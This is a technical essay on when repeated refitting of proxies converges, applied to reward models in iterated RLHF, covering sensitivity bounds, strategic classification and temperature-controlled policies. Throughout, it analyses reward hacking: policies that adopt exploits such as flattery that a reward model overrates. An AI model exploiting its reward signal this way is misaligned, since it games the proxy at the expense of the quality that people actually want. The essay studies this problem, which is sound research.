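# Whether capable optimizers break the sensitivity bounds that make repeated refitting converge

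## Refitting loops and the theorem on when they settle

Many decisions rely on a *proxy*, a score that stands in for something harder to measure. Banks score loan applicants for the risk of default. Developers of language models train a *reward model*, a network that predicts which of two answers a human would prefer, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Whoever gains from a high score has reason to look for ways to raise it, and some of those ways do nothing for the real goal. Economists know this as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

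How far the decay goes depends on whether anyone repairs the proxy. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a human who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that optimizes a proxy covering only some of them. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy of this kind eventually leaves the human arbitrarily worse off, because the machine keeps reducing the attributes that the proxy omits. They also showed that the human gains from each correction if the human replaces the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the current state. This second result assumes that the machine wastes no resources and does not change the world much between corrections.

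Developers already do roughly this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training procedure just described. Many of them gather fresh human comparisons of the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and optimize against it again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, say it is uncertain whether repeating these steps cures overoptimization, where further gains in proxy score come with losses in true quality. Repetition might only postpone the problem, or start a recurring cycle of new exploits, which are behaviours that the proxy scores highly and the true objective does not.

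The formal case for the cure rests on a theorem in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). Repeated refitting settles quickly if the provoked behaviour shifts only a little when the proxy changes and if the loss has enough curvature. A capable optimizer could violate the first condition by switching to a quite different exploit after a tiny change in its target. Whether that defeats the argument depends on the theorem's exact requirements.

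### The loop and its two targets

We write θ for the proxy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Once a proxy is in use, people or algorithms respond to it, so the data its owner collects afterwards depend on θ. The *response map* D(θ), which the literature calls the distribution map, gives the distribution of data that results from using the proxy with parameters θ. For the reward model, θ holds the network's weights. To sample from D(θ), a developer trains the language model, or *policy*, against reward model θ, collects pairs of answers from the policy, and asks humans which answer in each pair they prefer. We assume the humans always label correctly, so that any trouble comes from the shifting data alone.

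The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly proxy θ does on a data point z. For a reward model it is high when the network gave a low probability to the human's actual choice. *Refitting*, or repeated risk minimization in the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, means choosing the proxy with the least average loss on the data that the last proxy provoked:

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θₜ).

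This loop is an idealization because it uses only the newest data, whereas developers often keep older comparisons in the training set. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the response map also has no memory, so the environment reacts to each proxy as if it were the first. A developer who restarts the policy from the same checkpoint in every round comes close to this. If the developer instead continues training last round's policy, the outcome depends on the whole sequence of earlier reward models.

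A *stable point* is a proxy that refitting leaves unchanged, so G(θ) = θ. A *performative optimum* is the proxy with the least loss when each proxy is evaluated on the data it provokes itself, rather than all on one fixed dataset as in refitting. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check, because a single refit shows whether the proxy changes. Certifying an optimum requires knowing how every other proxy would perform after deployment.

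Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how the stable point differs from the optimum. A feature X is +1 or −1, and a forecaster announces ½ + θX as the probability of heads. The announcement shifts the true probability, which is ½ + μX + εθX. Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. When X is +1, the forecaster then announces 75 per cent, and heads comes up 75 per cent of the time. The optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), about 0.33. For the same X, the forecaster now announces 83 per cent, but the true figure is 77. The forecast is wrong, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggeration has made the coin more predictable. In their 2023 survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss this way *steering*, as opposed to learning. A reward model could in principle lower its loss by steering too, if it pushed the policy towards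 answers that are easy to rank. The performative optimum is therefore a benchmark for prediction and not necessarily what a developer wants.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem uses three constants. The first is the *sensitivity* of the response. The map D is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of proxies θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand, W₁ is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other. The constant ε caps how far the provoked data move, in this distance, per unit change in the proxy. The second constant, γ, is the least curvature of the loss as a function of θ. A loss with positive γ is *strongly convex*, meaning that it rises above its minimum by at least γ/2 times the squared distance from the minimizer. The third, β, measures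 *smoothness* by capping how much the gradient of the loss in θ may change per unit change in either the parameters or the data.

Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues combines them into one inequality:

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖, where ρ = εβ/γ.

If this *contraction ratio* ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and refitting approaches it from any start. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most ρ. Ten rounds cut the error a thousandfold at ρ = 0.5, but the same improvement may take nearly 700 rounds at ρ = 0.99. Only ρ can be compared across problems, because changing the parameters' units changes ε, β and γ but leaves ρ the same.

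The proof starts with two proxies, θ and θ′, and their refits, u = G(θ) and u′ = G(θ′). On the data that θ induces, the average loss has its minimum at u. Its curvature is at least γ, so its slope at u′ is at least γ‖u − u′‖.

On the data that θ′ produces, u′ is the minimum, so the slope there is zero (if the minimum sits on the edge of the permitted range, a slightly longer argument gives the same bound). The slope at u′ on the first data set can differ from zero only because the data are different. The data move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average, and the slope changes by at most β for each unit that they move, so the slope at u′ on the first data set cannot exceed εβ‖θ − θ′‖.

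Combining the two halves gives γ‖u − u′‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by γ gives the theorem's inequality, with ρ = εβ/γ. Curvature brings successive fits closer together, the shift in the data moves them apart, and ρ is the size of the second effect relative to the first. When ρ is below 1, refitting shrinks the distance between any two models, so Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees a single stable point.

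A one-dimensional example shows how refitting can converge or fail to converge. Suppose the loss is ½(z − θ)², so that each refit sets θ to the mean of the data, and β and γ both equal 1. Suppose also that the data produced in response to θ have mean 1 + εθ and a fixed spread. In this example ε may be negative, so the sensitivity is |ε|. Starting from θ = 0 with ε = 0.5, the refits give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, halving the distance to the stable point at 2 each time.

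With ε = −1.5, the refits give 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.625, swinging ever wider. This loop also has a stable point, at 0.4, because 1 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and that point is even the performative optimum. A designer who happened to deploy 0.4 could keep it permanently, but from any other start each refit lands 1.5 times as far from 0.4 as the last one, on the opposite side. If θ is confined to the range from −2 to 2, the swings still grow until they hit the limits, and the loop then alternates between 2 and −2 forever.

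Proving that a stable point exists takes much weaker assumptions than proving that refitting finds it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that any finite ε suffices for existence, as long as the parameters range over a closed and bounded convex set and the loss is convex and continuous. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the idea to 1954, when Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, answered the worry that a published forecast must falsify itself. They showed that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, some forecast comes true after publication. The condition ρ < 1 also guarantees that the stable point is unique and that refitting converges to it without knowledge of the response map.

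### Sufficient for every problem, necessary only for the worst

Proposition 3.6 of Perdomo and colleagues shows that if any one of the assumptions (strong convexity, smoothness or the bound on ε) is dropped, there are problems on which refitting never converges.

The example without strong convexity shows that refitting can fail to converge at any positive sensitivity. Let the loss be βzθ, a straight line in θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the response be a single point at z = εθ. Suppose the current proxy is 1. The data are then at ε, so the loss slopes slightly upwards and its minimum is at −1. When the designer deploys −1, the data move to −ε, the slope reverses, and the minimum returns to 1. Because the loss has no curvature, even a tiny change in the data can move the minimum from one end of the range to the other. Refitting therefore alternates between 1 and −1 for ever, however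 small ε is, and any starting value except 0 leads to the same cycle.

Adding a term γθ²/2 to the loss gives it the curvature it lacked. The refit of θ is then −ρθ, or the nearest permitted value, and the flips shrink to zero exactly when ρ is below 1. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding such a term, known as quadratic regularization, when a loss is convex but lacks curvature of its own.

Their example without smoothness uses a loss with a kink, and the fits alternate between 2 and −1/(2ε). Their example for the bound on ε uses squared loss with the response 1 + εθ from above. At ε = 1 there is no stable point. Above 1 a stable point exists, but the fits diverge to infinity from every other starting point. A response that jumps has no finite ε, so the theorem does not apply to it.

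The paper calls these results "necessary and sufficient conditions" for convergence, but "necessary" is easy to misread. The theorem guarantees convergence for every problem with ρ below 1. The proposition shows that for any β and γ, and an ε that puts ρ at 1 or more, refitting fails on *some* problem. It does not show that refitting fails on all such problems, or even on most. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner say more carefully that without one of the assumptions, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

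Refitting can converge even when a problem is far above the bound. For example, with the same loss ½(z − θ)², a higher θ might spread the responses out without moving their centre, so that half the data land at 1 + 10θ and the other half at 1 − 10θ. The sensitivity and ρ are then both 10. But the fit depends only on the mean of the data, which is always 1, so refitting settles after a single round. Something similar may explain why refitting converged for small values of ε in the credit-scoring simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, although only the setting ε = 0.01 met the condition.

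Later work has sharpened the worst-case results without changing this logic. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, proved that on some problem the error shrinks no faster than ρᵗ after t rounds, so no proof can establish a better general rate for plain refitting from ε, β and γ alone. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, call the conditions unavoidable "in a precise sense". They cite a 2026 result of Anagnostides and colleagues that computing a single stable point is PPAD-hard when ρ is above 1. PPAD is a class of problems, many of them about finding fixed points, whose hardest members have no known efficient solution. This result goes further than Proposition 3.6 because it concerns every algorithm that seeks a single stable proxy, not only refitting, but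 it too describes the most difficult instances.

If a capable optimizer pushes ρ above 1, the theorem no longer guarantees that the loop converges, but the loop still might. Predicting that a particular loop will fail also requires knowing which way the response moves. In the one-dimensional example, a response with slope −1.5 prevents convergence, while a response with sensitivity 10 that only widens the spread does not.

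### What a stable proxy is worth

If the loop settles, Theorem 4.3 of Perdomo and colleagues limits how far the result can lie from the performative optimum. If the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the data, every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum.

Let d be the distance between the two proxies, the stable point and the optimum. On the data that the stable point produces, the optimum's loss is higher than the stable point's by at least γd²/2, because of the curvature. Evaluating the optimum on the data it produces itself can lower its loss by at most Lεd. With each proxy evaluated on its own data, the optimum's loss must be no higher than the stable point's, so γd²/2 cannot exceed Lεd, and d is at most 2Lε/γ. The bound does not require ρ < 1 and holds for any stable point, however the designer found it.

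The result is reassuring for small ε, but for larger ε it can be uninformative even where refitting converges. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows this with a simple construction. In one dimension, let the response be a single point at z = εθ, let the loss be −βθz + γθ²/2, and let θ range from −1 to 1. The refit of θ is ρθ, so for any ρ below 1 the loop converges to the stable point at 0. The loss that a proxy incurs on its own data is (γ/2 − εβ)θ². Once ε exceeds γ/(2β), half the theorem's threshold, this loss is negative everywhere except at 0, so the stable point is the worst proxy in the range.

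With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, refitting from a starting value of 1 yields 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42. Each of these is the best possible fit to the data in hand, but the loss after deployment climbs from −0.25 towards 0, its highest value. Theorem 4.3 still holds, but its bound is uninformative here. Since L is 1, the theorem puts the optimum within 1.5 of the stable point, and every permitted proxy is already within 1 of it. With a wider range of parameters, the shortfall can be arbitrarily large.

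Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, since a designer there sees no data that conflict with the proxy. This comparison tempers Wolf and colleagues' claim that a stable reward model would not be over-optimized and would still perform optimally on the distribution it induces. It would be optimal relative to the other reward models that the same architecture can represent, and on average over the policy's answers. If none of those models can capture what is wrong with some exploit, a stable reward model may keep rewarding it, and another round of refitting would return the same weights.

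The guarantees of convergence and of closeness to the optimum both depend on ε, and there are reasons to expect a large ε in the cases of most interest. Wolf and colleagues apply Theorem 3.5 to their own loop and conclude that its response map is generally not ε-sensitive, because small changes in a reward model can lead to large changes in the policy that training produces. They infer only that fast convergence is no longer guaranteed, which is as much as the theorem allows. They argue from how such training works and do not estimate ε. Jessica, a blogger on Andrew Gelman's statistics site, had raised a similar doubt about human users in *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*. An update that makes a model more accurate can also make it contradict what its users expect. If they then stop trusting it and decide everything themselves, a small change in the parameters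 has caused a disproportionate change in behaviour.

Even if ε is large, as long as it is finite, a designer can in principle restore convergence by adding curvature to the loss until γ exceeds εβ, though the resulting proxy depends less on the data. If the response truly jumps, ε is infinite and no amount of curvature brings ρ below 1.

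## Jumps in the response when agents choose the single best option

The simplest response map with a jump is in Example 3.4 of Perdomo and colleagues. A forecaster announces one number θ between 0 and 1 for everyone and is scored by the squared error (y − θ)². The outcome y is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. After announcing 0, the forecaster sees only ones and refits to 1, then sees only zeros and refits to 0, and the cycle repeats. No stable point exists, because the best fit to the data is always 0 or 1 and each leads to the opposite outcome. The performative optimum is ½, which is always off by ½.

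The loss meets the convergence theorem's curvature and smoothness requirements (β and γ both equal 2), so only the response violates the theorem's conditions. Forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5 differ by 0.001 while their outcomes differ by 1, a ratio of 1,000, and the ratio grows without limit for closer pairs on opposite sides of the jump.

Refitting can converge even when the sensitivity is infinite. Suppose the rule in Example 3.4 is reversed, so that y is 1 when θ is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. The jump is just as large, but 0 and 1 are now both stable, and refitting reaches one of them in a single round. The original jump prevents convergence because a high forecast lowers the outcome. Exploits tend to work the same way. A reward model that overrates an exploit draws the policy towards it, correct labels then show that the exploit is bad, and the refitted model lowers its score. Once the policy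 stops using the exploit, the newest data contain no examples of it, so nothing in plain refitting keeps its score low.

### Agents who move to the boundary or stay put

Theorists have studied such responses mostly as *strategic classification*, in which an institution announces a rule for accepting people based on their features, and people can change those features at a cost. Take an exam with pass mark θ, and suppose that passing is worth raising one's mark by at most w. A candidate who is below the pass mark by less than w raises the mark to exactly θ, since a smaller increase would not earn a pass and a larger one would add cost for no further gain. Everyone else keeps their current mark. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) prove in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that, for any continuous cost that rises with distance, an agent who best-responds, meaning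 one who picks the option with the highest gain net of cost, moves exactly to the decision boundary or not at all.

Under their Proposition 1, if anyone moves, a positive share of the population ends up on the boundary, so the distribution of features has a spike there. Giving people different costs changes who moves but doesn't remove the spike. If people optimize only approximately, the spike spreads upwards, but still nobody stops just short of the boundary. Jagadeesan and colleagues doubt this model of behaviour, partly because observed credit scores and restaurant ratings show no such spike.

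Perfect optimization need not produce jumps, however. In the credit-scoring simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, applicants also choose their best option without error, but they care about the predicted probability of default rather than a yes-or-no decision. An applicant with features x gains −θ·x′ by changing them to x′, at a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε). Setting the derivative of gain minus cost to zero gives x′ = x − εθ. Every applicant therefore shifts by −εθ, and the sensitivity is exactly ε. The quadratic cost gives each applicant's objective a single maximum, which moves continuously with θ. A hard pass mark creates two separate local maxima, one at the candidate's own mark and one at the boundary, and a small change in θ can change which is higher, making the best response jump. Jumps are the more common case. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) describes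 the best response as typically discontinuous "in all but the simplest cases", and says this is why most research has kept to linear classifiers.

### Refitting a pass mark

Proposition 2 of Jagadeesan and colleagues appears to show that such jumps prevent refitting from converging. The institution classifies people by a threshold on one feature, and people whose original feature is higher are more likely to be qualified. It refits the threshold to minimize the share of people it misclassifies (*0-1 loss*). Stable thresholds exist if everyone best-responds, but if any fraction of the population, however small, never changes its feature, no threshold is even locally stable and refitting oscillates.

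In the exam example, suppose the original marks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a candidate's chance of being qualified equals the original mark, and w is 0.2. Without gaming, the best pass mark is 0.5. Now suppose that 90 per cent of candidates best-respond and 10 per cent never change their marks. At a pass mark of 0.5, the strategic candidates with original marks between 0.3 and 0.5 all move to exactly 0.5. Most of them are unqualified, so the examiner does better with a pass mark just above 0.5. The strategic candidates then move to the new pass mark, and the examiner raises it again. If the examiner changes the pass mark in steps of 0.01, it rises from 0.50 to 0.60 over ten rounds.

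At a pass mark of 0.60, the candidates in the spike are as likely to be qualified as not, so the examiner gains nothing by raising it further. If everyone were strategic, the pass mark would stay there. But the passive candidates with marks between 0.50 and 0.60 are mostly qualified, and the rule rejects them. No strategic candidates remain in that interval, so the examiner can lower the pass mark to 0.50 and newly admit only passive ones. The strategic candidates then aim for 0.50, and the pass mark starts rising again.

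The step size matters in this example because on a continuous scale a best refit may not exist. The examiner wants a threshold just above the spike, but every threshold above the spike is worse than one slightly closer to it. Jagadeesan and colleagues handle this by adding an idealized threshold immediately above the spike.

### What averaging over a population does

The sensitivity is finite here even though individual candidates jump, so infinite sensitivity cannot explain any failure of refitting. A candidate who was just willing to reach the pass mark drops back by 0.2 when it rises very slightly. But sensitivity measures how far the whole distribution moves, and only a few candidates are on the verge of giving up at any one pass mark.

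To turn this into a bound, suppose that the original marks have density at most b, so that an interval of length δ never holds more than a share bδ of the candidates. Raise the pass mark from θ to θ + δ, with δ smaller than w. Two groups move:

- Candidates who give up return from θ to their original marks. They make up at most bδ of the population, and each travels at most w.
- Candidates who now sit at the new pass mark make up at most bw of the population, and each travels at most δ.

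Adding the two products gives W₁(D(θ), D(θ + δ)) ≤ 2bwδ. The sensitivity is therefore at most 2bw, which is finite even though every strategic candidate either jumps or stays put. For the exam, b is 1 and w is 0.2, so the bound is 0.4. The passive tenth of the population lowers the bound to 0.36.

In Appendix E, Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that finite sensitivity does not guarantee a stable point under 0-1 loss. With a linear cost and evenly spread features, the response map of Proposition 2 has finite sensitivity, but no stable point exists. This agrees with the existence result of Perdomo and colleagues, which requires a convex and continuous loss. The 0-1 loss is neither, since it jumps from 0 to 1 as the threshold passes a candidate.

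Changing only the loss makes the pass mark converge. Suppose the examiner sets the pass mark at the previous round's average mark, which minimizes the average of ½(x − θ)², where x is a candidate's mark. Then β and γ are both 1, so ρ is at most 0.36 and the theorem applies. The loop settles faster than the theorem guarantees. For any pass mark between 0.2 and 1, the strategic candidates raise the average by 0.018, so the first refit gives 0.518 and the second gives the same number. The candidates still jump as before, so the cycle in Proposition 2 comes from combining their jumps with a loss that also jumps, and is not evidence that best-responding agents make ε infinite.

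The bound is reassuring only when people's original marks differ enough. If all the original marks lie in a band of width 0.02, the density is 50. Raising the pass mark by 0.01 can then make half the candidates give up at once, lowering their marks by about 0.2, so the sensitivity is at least 10. If everyone has the same original mark, the density is infinite and everyone's marks drop together, as in Example 3.4.

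The density of *switching points*, the values of θ at which individuals change their minds, has to stay bounded, and a bounded density of marks is not quite sufficient to ensure this. In Example 6 of the same appendix, marks are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the cost of moving from x to x′ is |x² − x′²|, so the first steps up from a mark of 0 have almost no cost. Candidates near 0 face almost identical total costs and give up almost together. When the pass mark rises from 1 to 1.01, about 14 per cent of the candidates give up. When it rises only to 1.0001, about 1.4 per cent do. That is ten times as many per unit of change, and the number per unit keeps growing as the change shrinks. (The example as printed confines θ to the range from 0 to 1, where nobody gives up, but its proof uses pass marks just above 1.) The sensitivity due to jumps is at most the density of switching points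 times the longest jump.

When people choose actions by comparing a prediction with a cutoff, a slightly different model changes the treatment only of those whose scores cross the cutoff, and they are few when scores are well spread out. This qualifies a claim in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026). The paper states that the response map is discontinuous whenever people choose actions this way, and it cites Example 3.4. Farina and Perdomo's earlier paper on online algorithms describes public schools that assign extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff, but this jump is between students with different scores under one model.

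The claim is correct for a model that gives everyone the same score, as the model in Example 3.4 does because it has no features to tell people apart. Most families of models include constant predictions, so no finite ε holds for the whole family. The response can still be smooth around a model that separates students well, and refitting that stays in such a region may never reach the jump.

### Agents who misread the rule

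Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a different remedy, *noisy response*. Each agent best-responds to θ + ξ instead of θ, where ξ is the agent's own error, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Some agents now aim slightly too high and others slightly too low, which spreads out the spike at the boundary and fills the gap below it. For threshold rules on one feature, they prove that a locally stable point exists under 0-1 loss and that, under mild conditions, one still exists when passive agents are added. This guarantee is modest because the threshold need only be a local minimum or a stationary point of the loss, so a refit that searches all thresholds may still move away from it.

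Their Lemma 11 bounds the shift in the population. It uses total variation, which measures how much probability mass has to move, regardless of distance:

TV(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ‖θ − θ′‖/(2σ).

The proof compares the rules that agents perceive under θ and θ′. Changing the rule shifts the bell curve of perceived rules by the same amount, and the two curves overlap almost completely when the shift is much smaller than σ. Each agent's response is a fixed function of the perceived rule and the agent's own features, and applying the same function to two distributions cannot increase the total variation between them.

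If no two possible feature values are more than R apart, each unit of mass travels at most R, so the Wasserstein sensitivity is at most R/(2σ). Jagadeesan and colleagues remark that convergence for smooth and strongly convex losses readily follows, but this requires R/(2σ) to be below γ/β. When β equals γ, the bound guarantees convergence only if σ exceeds half the range of the features, which would be a very large misreading. For smaller misreadings, the lemma guarantees only that a stable point exists under a convex loss. The true sensitivity may be well below the bound, because a varied population would lower it.

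Unlike the density argument, Lemma 11 does not require agents to differ. It holds even for a single agent who misreads the rule in a new random way each time. Random error in the optimizer can therefore protect against jumps as variety in a population does, but this protection disappears as σ falls to zero. For a language model, the corresponding quantity is the temperature, which sets how loosely the policy follows its score.

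### One policy instead of many agents

Usually a single policy is optimized against a reward model, and that policy can be a much more exact optimizer than a loan applicant. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses how the optimal policy depends on the reward. The optimal policy changes continuously with the reward as long as every situation has a single best action under the current reward and all nearby ones. If two actions tie for best in some situation, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make the optimal policy switch from one to the other.

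Xu's proof raises the long-run value of one tied action by a small amount η, then derives a reward function that produces these values. The new reward differs from the old one by less than 2η everywhere, yet the raised action is now the only best choice. Even if the agent had chosen evenly among m tied actions, the change moves a share (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is half for two actions and nine tenths for ten. The policy's achievable score changes only in proportion to the change in reward, so a developer watching the score would see almost no difference, even if the tied actions differ greatly in true quality.

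Xu argues that near-ties are common in language, where many continuations are equally acceptable. But for a finite set of actions, exact ties are exceptional. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders* (2024) gives a simple example. An agent on a line receives reward cx at position x, so it should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative. Small changes in c have no effect unless they change its sign. Such a policy has zero sensitivity almost everywhere and infinite sensitivity at isolated points. A refitting loop can still keep crossing one of these points, as in Example 3.4, where there is only one jump and every refit lands on the other side of it.

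Xu proves these results for one situation at a time. The data for refitting a reward model come from many prompts, and variation among prompts can smooth the response just as variation within a population does. Suppose a reward model adds θ to the score of any answer that opens with flattery, and the flattery lowers the rest of the score by an amount m that depends on the prompt. A policy that optimizes each prompt separately flatters wherever θ exceeds m, so its answer to each prompt changes abruptly when θ passes that prompt's m. If m is spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising θ from 0.49 to 0.51 increases the share of flattering answers from 49 to 51 per cent.

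This requires prompts that differ in m, the margin by which the exploit wins or loses, and not just in subject matter. If m lies between 0.495 and 0.505 on every prompt, the same change in θ takes the policy from flattering on no prompts to flattering on all of them, even if they range from cookery to tax law. An exploit that works equally well on almost any prompt, such as a phrase that the reward model overrates regardless of context, would have similarly uniform margins.

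The smoothing also depends on whether the policy can treat prompts differently. If margins are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the policy can only flatter always or never, it flatters when θ exceeds the average margin, 0.5. It therefore never flatters at θ = 0.49 and always does at 0.51. In a population, each agent picks a best option and the data average over those choices. This policy instead averages the score over all prompts and then makes a single choice, so variation among prompts doesn't smooth its response. Real policies fall somewhere between the two cases because they share parameters across prompts but can also tell prompts apart. In this respect, a more capable policy could respond *more* smoothly, since it can judge more finely where an exploit raises the score. The same capability may also help it find exploits that raise the score on every prompt, and those bring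 back the common jump.

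## How sensitivity grows with the strength of the optimizer

A policy that always gives the highest-scoring answer is an extreme case. RLHF usually penalizes the policy for departing from its starting behaviour, and the size of the penalty determines how closely the policy follows the score. Let π₀ be the starting policy, r(y) the proxy's score for answer y, and τ > 0 the *temperature*. Training looks for the policy π that maximizes

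(average of r(y) over y from π) − τ KL(π‖π₀).

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀, as the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers from π. The best policy under this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/τ)/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes τ log Z − τ KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and KL is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximizer. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call π* an exponential tilting of the starting policy. It describes an ideal, because practical training algorithms only approximate this objective, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

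For any two answers a and b, the formula gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π₀(a)/π₀(b)) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/τ).

If a scores higher than b, this ratio grows without limit as τ falls to 0, so the policy ends up giving only the top-scoring answers, which is the best response described in the previous section. If several answers tie for the top score, they share the probability in proportion to π₀.

Game theorists call this rule a logit response or smoothed best response. *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) describes how, when all options start out equally likely, an agent follows the same rule if it adds random Gumbel noise to each score and picks the option with the highest total. The spread of the noise is proportional to τ, so an agent with a low temperature makes small errors. The noisy response of Jagadeesan and colleagues is similar, but their agents misread the decision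 rule instead of the scores.

### The slope between two answers

Suppose there are two answers, equally likely at the start, and the first leads by Δ in score. Its probability is p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/τ)), and differentiating gives

dp/dΔ = p(1 − p)/τ.

Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, the slope is at most 1/(4τ), a maximum it reaches when the answers tie. This maximum is 0.25 at τ = 1 and 25 at τ = 0.01. If the first answer goes from a tie to a lead of 0.01, its probability rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent at τ = 1, but from 50 to 73 per cent at τ = 0.01.

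More answers to choose from do not make the worst case worse. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the same slope for one answer among many when only its own score changes. If all the scores change at once, the policy moves by at most s/(4τ) in total variation, where s is the largest change in the gap between any two scores. This follows from a lemma of Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves a bound of 1/(2τ) per unit change in the scores themselves and shows that no smaller constant works. The two results agree because one score can rise by a unit while another falls by a unit, which changes the gap by two. Nair notes that many earlier papers used a constant twice as large as necessary.

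These bounds lead to a value for ε. Suppose that a unit change in θ changes the gap between any two scores by at most s, that each data point contains one answer, and that no two data points are more than R apart. Then

ε ≤ sR/(4τ),

and the convergence theorem applies whenever τ is above sRβ/(4γ). (If each data point is a pair of independently sampled answers, the bound on ε doubles.) Halving the temperature doubles the bound, but it stays finite as long as τ is positive. This qualifies the statement by Wolf and colleagues that the response map in RLHF is generally not ε-sensitive. If training reached the exact optimum of the penalized objective and the scores changed at a bounded rate with θ, some finite ε would hold. It might still be far too large for the theorem, and real training runs may jump for reasons that the formula leaves out.

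The bound is weaker for agents that collect rewards over many steps. Xu proves that with an entropy bonus, which acts like a KL penalty towards uniformly random behaviour, the policy shifts by at most 1/(2τ(1 − g)) per unit change in reward, where g is the discount factor on future rewards. At g = 0.99 this is a hundred times the single-step bound, because a small change in reward at every step can add up to a large change in an action's long-run value.

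Mean-field games, which model very large populations, contain a similar loop. Each agent responds to the distribution of everyone's states, and these responses change that distribution. Akbaş and colleagues prove that repeated updating converges if the temperature exceeds an explicit threshold and the environment depends only weakly on the population. Their contraction constant generally grows without limit as the temperature falls to 0. They also cite Cui and Koeppl's finding that in finite games of this kind with exact best responses, the map from one round to the next is either constant or not Lipschitz, so its sensitivity is either zero or infinite.

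### How large a lead a rare exploit needs

An exploit may be so rare in the starting policy that nobody has seen it. Suppose its starting probability is one in a million and all ordinary answers have the same score. If the exploit scores Δ higher than they do, its odds after optimization are about 10⁻⁶ × exp(Δ/τ). The odds are even when Δ = τ ln(10⁶), or about 13.8τ. The exploit therefore needs a lead of about 13.8 at τ = 1, but only about 0.138 at τ = 0.01.

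The gap between two reward-model scores is usually the predicted log-odds that a human prefers the higher-scoring answer. A lead of 13.8 corresponds to predicted odds of a million to one in favour of the exploit, and a lead of 0.138 to a 53 per cent chance that it is preferred. At τ = 0.01, a small error in the reward model's score for a one-in-a-million answer can therefore lead the policy to give that answer half the time.

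The change is also abrupt. At τ = 0.01, increasing the exploit's lead from 0.10 to 0.18 raises its share of answers from 2 per cent to over 98 per cent. At τ = 1, the same increase leaves its share at about one in a million. Greater rarity gives little protection, because an exploit with a starting probability of one in a trillion needs only twice the lead. Rarity moves the steep part of the curve to a higher lead but leaves the maximum slope at 1/(4τ).

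Ordinary answers do differ in score, and a low temperature favours the best of them too. This makes it harder for an exploit to take over, because it has to outscore those answers and not just the average one. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), optimization changes the frequency of any trait by the trait's covariance with exp(r/τ) across the starting answers, divided by Z. At low τ, the few highest-scoring answers account for most of the sum of exp(r/τ). A trait that lowers the score on average can therefore become common if it appears in some of the best-scoring answers.

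### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also optimize against a reward model without training the policy. In *best-of-n sampling*, they draw n answers from π₀ and keep the one with the highest score, so a larger n means stronger optimization. Khalaf and colleagues study a variant in which n is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. If the scores of answers from π₀ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this variant almost reproduces the tilted policy. Its average score is about 1 − 1/μ for large μ, and the tilted policy's is about 1 − τ, so roughly 1/τ samples correspond to temperature τ.

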